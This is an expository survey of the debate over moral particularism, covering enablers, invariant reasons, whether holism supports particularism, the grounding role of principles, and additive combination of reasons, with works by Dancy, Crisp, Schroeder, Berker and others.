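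Dancy thinks that even if we combined the promise with everything that enables it to be a reason, the combination would not itself be a reason. It would guarantee that it contains a reason, but that reason would still be the promise. The fact that nobody forced me to promise does not count in favor of doing what I promised, and combining it with the promise does not create a further reason. Dancy also asks why a reason should need a guarantee at all.

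*Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* objects that Dancy has misdescribed his opponents. They don't combine a favorer and an enabler into a larger favorer, because they never accepted that the two were separate. The objection is fair, since someone who thinks the reason is "I freely promised" will say that "I promised" is only part of it. Dancy can't reply simply by asking whether a consideration counts in favor on its own. Line 1 passes that test only if we assume ordinary circumstances, in which nobody forced me to promise and I can do what I said. If "on its own" meant that nothing else was true, the promise would fail the test too.

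Cullity gives Dancy better support by comparing reasons with explanations. Suppose birds have damaged a vineyard, and the damage would have been less if the trees next to it had flowered before the harvest. The trees' failure to flower may explain the damage if they usually flower by then, but it would be odd to mention it if they never do. So the absence of something that would have prevented an outcome is not always part of the explanation. Cullity argues that a reason must be able to explain a rational person's action to that person, given what they normally expect. Duress would have stopped Maya's promise from being a reason, but in ordinary circumstances the absence of duress is not part of why she lends the car.

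Cullity also replies to Raz that the malice that stops a pleasure from being a reason can itself be a reason against the act, so the holist can still explain the difference by appealing to reasons. This reply works less well for duress, because the fact that someone forced me to promise need not count against doing what I promised. But Raz infers that whatever explains the difference is part of a reason, and that inference is doubtful anyway. Väyrynen argues that certain enablers play a role in normative explanation that we cannot capture by listing all the reasons why something is so.

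According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, A. W. Price raises a different worry about complete reasons. If reasons are large collections of facts, the same reason may seldom occur twice, and it becomes unclear whether people ever act for reasons. Metz makes a similar argument. A reason for someone to act must be one that the person could act on, but the conditions that would defeat a reason may be endless, and nobody could act on an endless list of them.

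These worries depend on how long the list is. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* says it is hard to think of more than three or four enablers in any of Dancy's examples. A reason with four conditions could recur constantly, since most promises are freely made, possible to keep and innocent. Metz replies that the mere possibility of an endless list is enough for the argument. But even if some reasons had endless lists of conditions, it would not follow that all did. Raz can also say that people usually act on part of a complete reason. By his definition, any fact in a complete reason may itself be called a reason, so Maya acts for a reason when she lends the car because she promised. But this definition also makes her ability to lend the car a reason, which Dancy denies, as do McKeever and Ridge.

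### Morality or counting

Hooker thinks that Dancy's distinctions are unnecessary, and argues in *Moral Particularism and the Real World* (2008) that they would not entail particularism even if they were correct. According to Vorobej, Hooker replies to some of Dancy's examples by finding one complex reason where Dancy sees a reason and a condition, and to others by finding two or more separate reasons. In the intensifier example, "she needs help that only I can give" might be a single reason, and a stronger one than "she needs help". Some philosophers accept the distinctions and still defend principles, which supports Hooker's second claim. According to Hooker's *Introduction* (2013) to a collection of essays on Dancy's work, Stephen Darwall accepts all of Dancy's roles but argues that morality needs general principles because people can be accountable only to rules that everyone can know.

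Much of the dispute over complete reasons seems to be about which facts to count as part of a reason. Cullity observes that the two sides can agree about when someone has a reason and disagree only about what it consists of. Dancy and Raz can both say that Maya has a reason to lend the car if she promised freely, and that a coerced promise gives her none. Raz's complete reasons never vary because of how he defines them, not because of anything about promises. The facts in a complete reason entail that there is a reason, so they cannot all be present in a case where there isn't one.

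This kind of disagreement arises easily in English. Fogal, in *Reasons, Reason, and Context*, distinguishes "reasons", which we can count, from "reason", which we have more or less of. Maya may have several reasons to lend the car, and she may also have a lot of reason to lend it. Fogal compares this with lights and light. We explain what lights are by saying that they give off light, not the other way round, and he thinks that reasons likewise help to explain why there is reason to do something. He concludes that philosophers should not rest much on how people talk about reasons, and that attention to this language undermines the main argument for particularism. On this approach, it matters little whether we call the promise the reason and the lack of coercion an enabler, or treat both as parts of one explanation.

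Even if everyone adopted Fogal's vocabulary, philosophers could still disagree about whether Maya's promise to a drunk man counts at all, and about whether the number of conditions on promising is finite. If it is, a generalist can write them all into a principle about promises, whether they are parts of the reason or only enablers of it.

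## Reasons that may never change direction

Even someone who thinks that a promise can count for nothing may believe that other features always count the same way. The cruelty of an act and the suffering it causes seem always to count against it. Holists have counterexamples to nearly every such feature. But McNaughton and Rawling argue that a single fact may count both for and against the same act, so a counterexample must show that the feature no longer counts in its usual direction.

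### Promises, lies and pleasures

Ross held that a promise always gives some reason to keep it. Dancy replies, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, with the case of someone who has promised not to keep their next three promises. Suppose Maya promises this to a friend on Monday, and on Tuesday she promises to lend her brother the car. Lending it would break Monday's promise, so Tuesday's promise now counts against lending it. But her brother knows nothing about Monday's promise and is relying on her, so Tuesday's promise still seems to count in favor too. Maya could say that Monday's promise never bound her, because nobody can acquire a duty to let other people down, but then Monday's promise would give no reason to keep it, which also contradicts Ross's claim. Ross's best reply is that Tuesday's promise counts both ways. That reply doesn't work for coerced promises, so he can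 defend only a narrower claim about freely made promises.

Truth-telling is easier to challenge. Dancy remarks that with a little ingenuity we can find a case in which the truth of a statement is a reason not to make it. If a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding, "She's in the cellar" is a terrible thing to say because it is true. If we give him a false answer instead, the fact that it is a lie may not count against it at all. Cullity explains that we normally avoid deceiving people out of respect for their pursuit of their own ends, and the murderer's end deserves no respect. A defender of truth-telling can insist that dishonesty still counts against the false answer but is outweighed by the victim's life. This reply is harder to make about Dancy's other example, a game in which lying is part of the fun, because the players have agreed to the lying and the game would be worse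 if everyone told the truth.

Pleasure does not always count in favor of an action if a sadist's enjoyment of his victim's pain is no reason to let him continue. Ross accepted something like this in a passage that McNaughton and Rawling quote, where he says that a pleasure may not be good if the person doesn't deserve it or if it expresses a bad disposition. A generalist might therefore say that *non-sadistic* pleasure always counts in favor. Cullity points out that sadism is unlikely to be the only exception. Some people enjoy watching others come to harm without bearing them any malice, and some enjoy destroying things when nobody gets hurt. The only short description that rules out every exception is evaluative, such as "innocuous pleasure", and we must already know which pleasures are objectionable to apply it.

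Utilitarians can avoid this by saying that the sadist's pleasure does count but the victim's pain outweighs it. This is plausible when there is one sadist. But if a large enough crowd enjoys the spectacle, their combined pleasure will outweigh the pain. Many people would rather give up the claim that such pleasure counts than accept that the spectacle should continue.

### Considerateness, cruelty and justice

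Thick concepts such as "considerate", which both describe and evaluate an act, may supply better candidates for reasons that never change direction. Dancy says that it may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that this is hardly a reason to do it, because what the torturer is doing prevents his discomfort from mattering in the usual way. An atomist can reply that wiping his brow is bad because it helps him carry on. We can separate the two explanations by imagining that he has finished for the day and that wiping his brow would not help anyone commit torture. Some people will then think that his comfort counts a little, while others will still think that it counts for nothing. The example is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that even the comfort of wicked people matters.

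Dancy also thinks that a cruel response can sometimes be what the circumstances call for. Perhaps only a cruel remark will stop a bully. But if the remark was no more hurtful than it had to be, we might prefer to call it harsh, and if it was more hurtful, its cruelty still seems to count against it. The danger for the generalist is that cruelty then always counts against an act only because we don't use the word when it doesn't. Aristotle said something similar about adultery, theft and murder, in a passage that Sandis (2021) discusses in *Virtue Ethics and Particularism*. Their names already imply that they are bad, so nobody can commit adultery with the right woman at the right time.

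Particularists disagree about whether the justice of an act always counts in its favor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism, McNaughton and Rawling accept that it does, while Dancy does not. Sandis gives the example of buying a present for a close friend on impulse, and says it would be vicious to make sure first that the present kept one's treatment of all one's friends just. He also mentions the parable of the Prodigal Son, in which a father holds a feast for the son who has squandered everything. The elder son, who has always behaved well and never had a feast, complains that this is unjust. His father doesn't argue that it is just, but replies that the younger son was lost and is now found.

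Neither case clearly shows that justice can count against an act. If the elder son is right, the feast may be unjust but still worth holding, because love outweighs justice. The example of the present shows that *thinking* about justice can be a mistake, since a friend who calculates is less of a friend, but it doesn't show that a present is any worse for being just.

### Suffering

In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp proposes that the fact that an action causes suffering to a non-rational being always counts against it. The restriction to non-rational beings excludes many of the usual counterexamples. Satan may deserve his pain, and a marathon runner may choose hers, but a rabbit can't deserve pain or decide that it is worth having. The principle also contains no moral word, such as "cruel", that we could decline to apply in awkward cases.

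A holist could look for a case in which an animal's pain does some good. An electric fence may keep a cow off a busy road, and it works only because the shock hurts, so the pain counts in favor of the fence. But a fence that kept the cow off the road painlessly would be better, which suggests that the pain also counts against this one. Crisp's candidate seems the hardest to refute.

McNaughton and Rawling make a similar claim about causing someone else undeserved harm. They imagine a man who threatens to inflict undeserved harm on several people unless you inflict it on one. The harm you would do is then a reason to act, because it would prevent more harm of the same kind, but it is also still a reason not to act. They call such a feature a universal reason, meaning that it always counts in one direction, even if it sometimes also counts in the other. Their example depends more on moral judgment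 than Crisp's, because we need to know what people deserve before we can apply it.

Cullity's candidate for a reason that never changes direction is inflicting suffering on others for one's own enjoyment. He thinks it would be wrong to hurt an evil megalomaniac *for fun*, even if the megalomaniac deserves to suffer and hurting him is the only way to save the world. Cullity says we can find more candidates by taking a feature that sometimes counts in favor of an action, such as enjoyment, picking out a class of cases in which it doesn't, and including the motive in the description. This gives "stealing for enjoyment" and "annoying someone for enjoyment".

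The second of these is doubtful, because friends tease each other. A more general problem is that someone who could save the world by hurting the megalomaniac should surely do it, even if she would be doing it for fun. Ross would say that her motive makes her act less admirable but no less right, just as a man who pays a debt only because he fears the law still does the right thing. On that view, Cullity has found motives that are always bad, not features that always count against an act.

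Cullity calls his position weak particularism about reasons, the view that some descriptive considerations change their valence and others never do. It sounds like common sense, but its defenders have to argue against both atomists and global holists. Against atomists, they must show that a consideration can be a reason in one case without being a reason in every case. The quickest way to show this would be to adopt global holism, on which the significance of every descriptive feature depends on its context, but that would also rule out the invariant reasons that weak particularists believe in.

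Cullity therefore needs another explanation of why some reasons vary. He observes that many of these reasons refer to something that can have good or bad content. People can enjoy good things or bad ones, and can promise to do either. "I would enjoy it" leaves the content open, so its valence can change, whereas "I would enjoy hurting him" specifies bad content, so its valence is fixed. This explanation works well for enjoyment and promises. It is less helpful in explaining why an animal's suffering should always count, since suffering isn't directed at anything good or bad.

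### A fixed core

Generalists don't have to claim that every reason is invariant. Ross distinguished underived duties, such as the duty to keep promises, from duties that derive from them. Dancy illustrates this with his son Hugh, who expects to see him in London. Hugh's expectation sometimes gives Dancy a reason to go and sometimes doesn't, depending on whether it is connected with something more basic, such as a promise. On this view, morality has a core of invariant reasons and a periphery of variable ones, and a counterexample counts against generalism only if it concerns a reason in the core.

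McNaughton and Rawling agree with Dancy that a lie in a game need not count against anything. But they claim that whenever there is a moral reason not to lie, there is also a universal reason, such as that the lie harms an innocent person or breaks faith with someone. They acknowledge that this may not be very interesting, since it is part of the idea of fidelity that one always has reason not to breach it.

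Crisp puts the virtues in the core. He points out that we can easily explain Dancy's variations in terms of virtues and vices. Doing something enjoyable is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel. Breaking the law is sometimes unjust, but sometimes justice requires it. For Crisp, then, the ultimate reasons are that an act is prudent, cruel or just, and these don't vary. Enjoyment and illegality are reasons only when they are connected with one of these ultimate reasons. He therefore objects that all Dancy's examples concern non-ultimate reasons. If he is right, the examples show only that the periphery varies, which he already accepts.

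The objection works well against the example of the protester who breaks an intrusive law, but less well against the example of wiping the torturer's brow, because considerateness looks like one of Crisp's own virtues. Crisp's answer, as Michael Lacewing describes it in a review of *Ethics without Principles*, appeals to the unity of the virtues, the doctrine that each virtue requires the others. Mercy can't make an act wrong, because a wrong act would not be properly merciful. By the same reasoning, wiping the torturer's brow would not be properly considerate. Dancy responds mainly by rejecting the unity of the virtues. But even if he accepted it, there would be a problem, because we would have to know whether mercy was appropriate before we could call an act merciful, so mercy could hardly help us decide what to do.

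Cullity objects that Crisp's ultimate reasons are not the reasons people act on. Cullity goes to the pub because he would enjoy it, not because it would be prudent, even though he wouldn't go if it were imprudent. Crisp could reply that an ultimate reason explains why the enjoyment counts, and that people need not have it in mind when they act. Crisp later defended a different core. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons and the Good*, a review of a later book of his, he holds that only facts about welfare provide ultimate reasons. This core fits his claim about animals more easily than a core of virtues does, since suffering is directly a matter of welfare. Justice and mercy would then matter only through their connection with how well someone's life goes.

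### Virtues, vices and character

Virtue and vice may not behave in the same way. Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, holds that an act is right if and only if it is virtuous overall, and that it is virtuous in a particular respect if it hits the target of the relevant virtue. Benevolence, for example, aims at people's good. An act can hit the target without coming from a good character, and a good person's act can miss it. Policymakers acting out of concern for the environment might still cause a disaster through unavoidable ignorance, and their policy would then not be environmentally friendly.

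Rebecca Stangl also thinks that an act is right insofar as it is virtuous overall, but she defends an asymmetry between virtues and vices. An act's kindness may count for it, against it or not at all, whereas its cruelty always counts against it. Swanton's notion of a target may help explain this. Suppose a judge gives a violent criminal the kindest sentence she can. She hits the target of kindness, but the kinder the sentence is, the more unjust it becomes. Viciousness, by contrast, is a failure to respond as one should, which always counts against an act. Merely missing a target doesn't make an act vicious, since nobody has to be generous on every occasion.

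This makes the asymmetry plausible, but it depends on how we use the words. If "kind" meant "kind in the way the situation calls for", kindness would be as invariant as cruelty. If "cruel" meant only "intended to hurt", cruelty could vary too, as Dancy thinks it does.

Stangl also raises a problem for the view that virtuous features can count against an act. If the courage of an act can make it wrong, why should we encourage people to be courageous? Sandis answers by separating character from action. "Be honest" tells people what kind of person to be, and he thinks it holds without exception, but it doesn't imply that honesty always counts in favor of an act. Lying to a Nazi officer at the door doesn't make a member of the resistance dishonest, just as surviving a fall onto a pillow doesn't make a glass unbreakable. He also compares virtues with raisins. Good raisins can spoil a pizza, but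 they are still good raisins, and their goodness isn't what spoils it.

Sandis is thus a generalist about character and a particularist about acts. Tanesini (2025), in *Non-Idealised Virtue Epistemology as Particularist Virtue Theory*, defends a similar combination for intellectual virtues. Some philosophers think that a trait such as open-mindedness may stop being a virtue for people surrounded by misinformation. Tanesini argues that a better explanation of such examples is that the reasons for particular actions vary while the virtues stay the same.

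The drawback of this stability is that the principles about character give little guidance on what to do. Sandis describes honesty as a disposition to tell the truth to the right degree, for the right reason and when the situation calls for it. Honesty in that sense is almost bound to be a virtue, but someone wondering whether to tell a friend the truth learns nothing from it. Sandis accepts this because he doesn't think virtue ethics should prescribe actions.

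### What one invariant reason would prove

If Crisp is right that the suffering of a non-rational being always counts against an act, then strong holism and principle eliminativism are false. Dancy's cautious particularism could still be true, because someone could think well about promises and jokes without relying on any principle about animals. Dancy therefore says that finding a few invariant reasons is "nothing to the point". Generalists must show that variable reasons could not exist without invariant ones.

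McNaughton and Rawling admit that they have no argument for this, and even say that universal reasons are not needed for any purpose. They regard universal reasons simply as part of how practical reasons are arranged, and don't think people should decide what to do by deducing it from principles. So they agree with Dancy about dependence, even though they believe in principles such as "breaches of fidelity always count against an act".

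Dancy thinks that Crisp does better, because Crisp tries to explain why there has to be a core. If enjoyment counts in favor only when it is prudent or kind, then without prudence and kindness it would never count. This shows that enjoyment depends on other reasons, but those reasons are invariant only if prudence and kindness never vary themselves. Dancy can explain each variation by some further difference between the cases, and he can do the same again if that feature varies. Crisp needs to show that such explanations must end with a feature that never varies.

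McNaughton and Rawling suggest where we might find reasons that never change direction. They think that people have a reason to do something only if it would produce some benefit or good. Benefit is a poor candidate for an invariant reason, because a benefit to someone who deserves harm may be bad. The good is a better candidate, but McNaughton and Rawling concede that it may be so close to the idea of a reason that the connection is uninteresting. A particularist could accept that the good always counts in favor of an act and still deny that this tells us which features of the act make it good.

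## Whether holism supports particularism

Dancy and another leading particularist, Margaret Little, have used the holism of reasons as an argument against moral principles. If moral reasons vary with their context as holists believe, they argue, no informative general principle can capture how these reasons behave. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A feature that is a moral reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another.
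2. If a feature's valence changes in this way, no general principle can state when the feature counts and in which direction.
3. If no general principle can state this, then what makes actions right or wrong does not depend on principles.
4. Therefore, what makes actions right or wrong does not depend on principles.

Even if holism (step 1) is true of every moral reason, step 2 does not follow, because the way reasons change from case to case may itself follow a rule. A shop can open at different times on different days and still keep to a timetable. Väyrynen also notices a smaller gap, which is that holism concerns what counts in favor of an action, whereas particularism about standards concerns what makes an action right. Dancy admits that one of these could be holistic without the other, though he thinks that would be surprising. Most criticism has concerned step 2.

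### Rules for variable reasons

Väyrynen offers the principle that a promise to do something is necessarily a reason to do it, unless the promise was made under deception or duress. A holist can accept this principle, because in it the promise is the reason and the absence of deception or duress is an enabler. An atomist would prefer the principle that a *free and informed* promise is always a reason. The two principles have the same implications in every case and differ only in the explanation.

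McKeever and Ridge use the example of pleasure, which may count in favor of an action except when it is malicious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism, they also argue that Kant was arguably a holist about happiness. On this reading, the fact that an action would make someone happier counts in its favor when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. If that is right, Kant was firmly committed to principles while accepting that an important reason varies with context. Väyrynen thinks Kantians could extend this to other reasons by using the categorical imperative to explain when lying or breaking a promise counts against an action, instead of treating a violation of the imperative as the reason itself. He adds that nobody has yet worked out a holist moral theory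 of this kind in detail.

A toy example with invented numbers, which comes from none of these philosophers, makes the point more exactly. Suppose feature A contributes 2 in favor of an action when feature B is absent, and 2 − 5 when B is present. Let *b* be 1 if B is present and 0 if it is absent. Then:

contribution of A = 2 − 5*b*

A contributes +2 without B and −3 with it, so its valence flips, but one formula covers every case. An atomist could reach the same totals by saying that A always contributes +2 and B contributes −5 of its own. We can rule this out by stipulating that B contributes nothing in cases without A, so that B is not a reason and only changes what A contributes.

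Dancy has conceded the logical point, admitting that he was sometimes "rash enough to claim that, given holism, moral principles are impossible". To repair the argument, a particularist would have to show that reasons vary too irregularly for any principle to describe. The toy example can be made irregular. If ten other features could affect A, there would be 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations, and A might contribute a different amount in each, with no formula shorter than the full list. If endlessly many features could affect A, there might be no finite list. But holism is true in both the irregular version and the simple one, so we cannot infer from holism which one morality resembles.

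This may be why particularists often also claim that almost anything could be a moral reason in the right context, even the color of someone's shoelaces. McKeever and Ridge observe that codifying morality would look much more plausible if the number of possible reasons were finite and manageable. They think it is, because they think people could not otherwise have the moral knowledge they do.

Schroeder argues in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* that even an open-ended supply of exceptions would not show that there is no rule. No description of part of the world guarantees that all swans are white, because the claim covers all swans and there may be a black one somewhere else. This doesn't mean that swans are too irregular to generalize about. Schroeder thinks claims about reasons are similar, because they usually concern fairly weighty reasons, and a reason's weight depends on there being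 no attenuators anywhere in the situation. Some further fact could therefore always make such a claim false. He concludes that normative claims are holistic because they are general. This explains how a short rule could have endless exceptions, but the rule is informative only if we can say in general what makes something an attenuator. Schroeder has a conjecture about this, but a particularist will doubt that any such account is possible.

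### Cosmic accidents

Dancy replies to the counterexamples that holism supports particularism indirectly. Holism does not rule out principles, but given holism, he thinks it would be a "cosmic accident" for reasons to behave in a way that principles could capture. Little had used the same phrase in 2000. A principle that captured only an accidental pattern would be no use as a standard. If everyone on a bus happens to be left-handed, this doesn't explain why any of them is, and we can't infer from it that different passengers would have been left-handed too.

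McKeever and Ridge answer that whether principles are accidents depends on what moral properties are, not on whether reasons vary. Suppose that being good simply is being a non-malicious pleasure. Pleasure would then be good in some cases and not in others, as holists say, but the principle describing this would be no more accidental than the fact that water contains hydrogen. Few people would accept this account of goodness, and malice is probably not the only thing that can spoil a pleasure. But McKeever and Ridge need the account only to show that someone could accept holism and still have a good explanation of why reasons follow a pattern.

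Dancy's own treatment of invariant reasons weakens his reply. He allows that some reasons may be invariant because of their content, and he would presumably not call this an accident. But the content of a variable reason could equally determine how it varies. If promises matter because they let people freely bind themselves to each other, it is no coincidence that coerced promises don't count. The nature of promising might require this pattern even though the nature of reasons as such does not.

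A particularist could try to show that moral properties have no nature that would produce such patterns. Many particularists are non-naturalists, who deny that goodness or rightness is identical with any natural property. This makes it harder to see why natural features should be connected with moral ones in a lawlike way. But this argument would rest on non-naturalism, and holism would add little to it. The particularist would also have to explain why Moore, perhaps the best-known non-naturalist, was wrong to think there were moral principles.

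### Intrinsic reasons

Schroeder suggests in *A Matter of Principle* that critics of the argument have missed what Dancy cares about. The consistency of holism with generalizations seems too obvious for Dancy to have overlooked. A generalization only has to sort the possible cases into those where a feature is a reason for an action, those where it is a reason against it, and those where it is neither. Dancy also knew of McKeever and Ridge's examples, yet he spent about half of *Ethics without Principles* on the connection between holism and particularism. Schroeder infers that Dancy's real target is a view about how reasons are explained.

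Ross rejected Clarkean generalism, with its core of intrinsic wrongs, because he thought any duty could be outweighed. But his view of prima facie duties, which Schroeder calls Rossian generalism, has the same structure. On this view, there can be prima facie duties only if some kinds of action are prima facie duties in their own right, whatever the circumstances. In terms of reasons, the view is that no feature is a reason unless some feature is intrinsically a reason.

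Holism is clearly relevant to this claim. If strong holism is true, nothing is intrinsically a reason, although there are many reasons. If only weak holism is true, there may be some intrinsic reasons, but too few for all the others to derive from them. Schroeder's interpretation also explains why Crisp and Raz resist holism so strongly. When Dancy says that a promise is a reason only if some enabler is present, they assume there must be a more basic reason behind it.

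The same interpretation explains Dancy's long discussion of Moore, who thought that nothing is good unless something is intrinsically good. Moore and Ross make claims about how things *must* be, so Dancy thinks he can refute them by describing another way things could be. Schroeder points out that a follower of Ross could agree that Dancy's description is coherent but deny that reality could fit it, in which case Dancy would have to show more than coherence.

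General explanations could survive even if Dancy is right about intrinsic reasons. Schroeder's example is divine command theory, which holds that everything wrong is wrong because God forbids it. Many philosophers assume that if lying is wrong because God forbids it, this must be because disobeying God is wrong and lying is a way of disobeying him. Schroeder calls this assumption the Standard Model Theory. Divine command theorists cannot accept it, because they would have to say that disobeying God is wrong because he forbids it, and on the standard model that explanation works only if disobeying him is already wrong. They must say instead that God's prohibition makes lying wrong, although disobedience is not wrong in its own right.

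A theory of reasons could have the same structure. Someone might hold that a promise is a reason when, and because, God commands people to keep promises, without counting the command as a second reason. If God could have commanded otherwise, every reason could have failed to be a reason, so strong holism would be true, but a single principle would explain every variation. Schroeder therefore thinks Dancy has found a widespread assumption to reject, but has exaggerated what follows from rejecting it. He also suggests that generalists could retreat one level further than Ross and look for features that are intrinsically defaults.

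### What principles explain

Divine command theorists claim that God's prohibition *makes* actions wrong, which is more than saying that God forbids all and only wrong actions. Philosophers now often discuss such claims in terms of grounding. One fact grounds another if it makes the other the case without causing it, as when a boy can't legally vote because he is only eight. A fact can also partly ground another. A ball's being crimson fully grounds its being red, but only partly grounds its being red and round.

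David Enoch argues in *How Principles Ground* (2019) that moral principles help ground particular moral facts. Suppose you promised to send off a paper by Friday. On his view, you ought to send it both because you promised to and because of the principle that you ought to keep your promises. Gideon Rosen explores a similar view in *What is a Moral Law?* (2017). Similarly, whether someone owes a parking fine seems to depend both on where they parked and on what the law is.

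Berker (2019), in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that this cannot be right. Suppose Maya breaks her promise to her sober brother because she can't be bothered to find the keys. There are two ways to state the principle that is supposed to help make this prima facie wrong:

- **With a "because":** Necessarily, if an action breaks a promise, that *makes* it prima facie wrong. If this is true, then Maya's breaking her promise is already enough to make her action prima facie wrong, and the principle has nothing to add.
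- **Without a "because":** Necessarily, if an action breaks a promise, it is prima facie wrong. This tells us only that the two things always go together, which is not enough for an explanation. Necessarily, anything red and round is red, but nobody would explain why a ball is red by saying that it is red and round and citing this truth.

Berker prefers the version with "because". On his view, principles specify which features explain moral facts but play no part in explaining them. They may be only summaries of particular explanations, which he says "first emerge among the particular, and from there creep up to the general."

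Enoch replies by distinguishing two kinds of grounding. Maya's breaking her promise is enough to ground the wrongness *normatively*, but it grounds the wrongness *metaphysically* only in combination with the principle, so the principle is no longer redundant. Berker objects that if the two kinds of grounding are as unrelated as being someone's descendant and being their student's student, it is a mystery why a principle about one should contribute to the other. If we instead define normative grounding as metaphysical grounding with the help of a principle, then the principle has to mention itself, which Berker argues is viciously circular. Enoch answers that the connection lies in the nature of moral grounding. Berker dismisses this as "mystery mongering" in the seminar handout *An Application in Metaethics* (2021). That seems a little harsh, because every theory of grounding has to stop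 explaining somewhere, but Enoch still needs some account of why the two kinds are connected.

Rosen instead defends principles without a "because", and says that only some of them are moral laws that can help ground anything. He makes two proposals about which ones. The first, as the handout presents it, is that the nature of wrongness determines a list of features that could make actions wrong. Berker supposes that all killing is wrong, and that Gertrude kills Hugo on a Tuesday without needing to do so to save her own life. Killing on a Tuesday is then always wrong, but it isn't on the list. "Killing" and "killing that isn't needed to save one's own life" are both plausible items for the list, and every action of either kind is wrong. So Rosen must say that Gertrude's action is wrong for both reasons, although the people who thought self-defense made a difference were mistaken. The second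 proposal counts only the most basic necessities, and some others closely connected to them, as laws. Berker replies that this makes "whatever is wrong is wrong" a law, although it explains nothing.

A more promising response is that principles help facts to ground other facts without being among the grounds. Haderlie and Litland (2024), in *Grounding Legalism*, compare laws of grounding to mechanisms that take some propositions as inputs and produce others. A moral law would take "Maya broke her promise" and produce "Maya's action was prima facie wrong". They also compare laws to rules of inference, which let us move from premises to a conclusion without being premises themselves. Berker considered laws that govern grounding in a similar way, and objected that their content would have to refer to their own role in the explanation. Haderlie and Litland's laws may avoid this problem because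 they are relations, not statements.

This does not yet refute particularism. Haderlie and Litland's central thesis is that whenever some propositions ground another, they do so in accordance with a law. They think there are many laws, of different kinds, but they admit that the thesis is compatible with there being only one, grounding itself. So a particularist could accept the thesis and deny that there is an informative law about promises.

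There is also some positive evidence that principles explain moral facts. In *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, Fogal and Risberg argue that this view best accounts for supervenience. If the same principles apply everywhere, that would explain why two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. Berker's principles also hold necessarily, so they imply the same result, but he takes no position on what explains their necessity. *Moral Generalizations and Moral Explanatory Pluralism* appeals to a consensus among ethicists that principles are important in explaining moral facts. That is weaker evidence, because ethicists who look for explanatory principles may be satisfied with finding the features that explain those facts, as Berker's view allows.

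If Enoch is right, every wrong action is wrong partly because of a principle. The principles could contain exceptions for coercion and malice, so holism might still be true, but particularism about standards would be false. If Berker is right, no principle makes anything wrong. He doesn't deny that there are true moral principles or that they are short enough to state, so he doesn't call his view "particularism", though he says he would have if the name hadn't been taken.

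Berker's view is a problem for Väyrynen's formulation of particularism, on which morality in no way depends on true or valid principles. If dependence means grounding, particularism in this sense could be true even if utilitarianism were correct, since the happiness an action produces would make it right with no contribution from the principle of utility. Dancy plainly means to rule out utilitarianism, so he has to deny that the same few features explain what is right in every case, whether or not a principle is part of the explanation.

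## How reasons combine into a verdict

Utilitarians think that only pleasure and pain matter, and that we reach a verdict by adding up the pleasure, subtracting the pain, and choosing the act with the highest total. Dancy rejects both claims. He thinks that even someone who knew every reason in Maya's situation, with its valence and strength, might have no formula for working out what she ought to do.

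*Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes a three-level picture of morality that particularists share with many of their opponents. Non-normative facts, such as that Maya promised and that her brother is drunk, are at the bottom. These facts give rise to reasons, each with a valence and a weight, and the reasons together make each available act right or wrong. The *combinatorial function* covers this last step, taking the valence and weight of every reason in a situation as input and giving the rightness or wrongness of each available act as output.

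A function in this mathematical sense is a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs, so if reasons settle verdicts, there must be a function from reasons to verdicts. A single function can combine reasons differently in different cases, as "add the two numbers if both are even, and otherwise multiply them" is one function. Particularists deny only that anyone could write the moral function down in a finite formula.

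### Adding up the reasons

The combinatorial function is additive if we can calculate it by adding up the weights of the reasons for each act, subtracting the weights of the reasons against it, and comparing the totals. With invented weights, Maya's choice on Friday evening might look like this:

| Act | Reasons for | Reasons against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the keys | Her promise, 4 | The danger, 50 | −46 |
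| Keep the keys and stay at home | A quiet evening, 1 | None | 1 |
| Keep the keys and drive him herself | He gets where he is going, 3 | She is tired, 1 | 2 |

If the right act is always the one with the highest total, Maya ought to drive her brother. But then staying at home is wrong by a margin of 1, and almost everything anyone does will be wrong by a similar margin. A satisficing rule counts every act with a high enough total as right, but it needs a threshold. So there are many additive functions, and philosophers who agree that reasons should be added can still disagree about verdicts.

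Perhaps each reason needs more than one weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes Joshua Gert's view that a reason has two. Its *justifying weight* is how good it is at making an act permissible, and its *requiring weight* is how good it is at making the alternatives impermissible. Suppose you could save a child from a burning building but would be severely burned. Most people think you may either go in or stay out. In the entry's illustration, avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 but a requiring weight of only 5, while the child's life has 100 of each. An act is permissible if no alternative has a requiring weight greater than the act's justifying weight. Staying out is permissible because 500 is more than 100, and going in is permissible because 100 is more than 5. If each reason had only one weight, both acts could be permissible only if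 the two reasons were exactly balanced, and a second child in the building would then make going in compulsory.

Adding can also give the wrong total. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain. If heat counts 4 against running and rain counts 3, adding them gives 7 against. But rain makes heat easier to bear, so together they might count only 2 against. A common reply is that both reasons are derivative, and that we should weigh the misery of running instead. But adding fundamental reasons can also give the wrong total when they overlap. The fact that shooting Vic would cause him pain is a reason not to shoot him, and so is the fact that it would cause him severe pain, but adding the two counts the same pain twice.

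Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, defends the comparison with a scale against problems about context and aggregation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks reasons for fully specified acts always add up if they are fundamental and don't overlap, and if we hold fixed every condition that enables, disables, strengthens or weakens them. On this view, context determines what each reason weighs before we add the weights together.

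### The additive fallacy

In 1975 James Rachels compared two cases that differ in only one feature to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones sets out to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Jones seems to behave just as badly as Smith. Rachels concluded that when killing is worse than letting die, something else about the case must explain why.

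Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, the inference depends on the assumption that if a feature matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. Kagan thought that this assumption depends on another, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features. But the effects might multiply instead, and then raising one factor from 1 to 2 would make a difference of 10 when the other is 10, and no difference when the other is 0.

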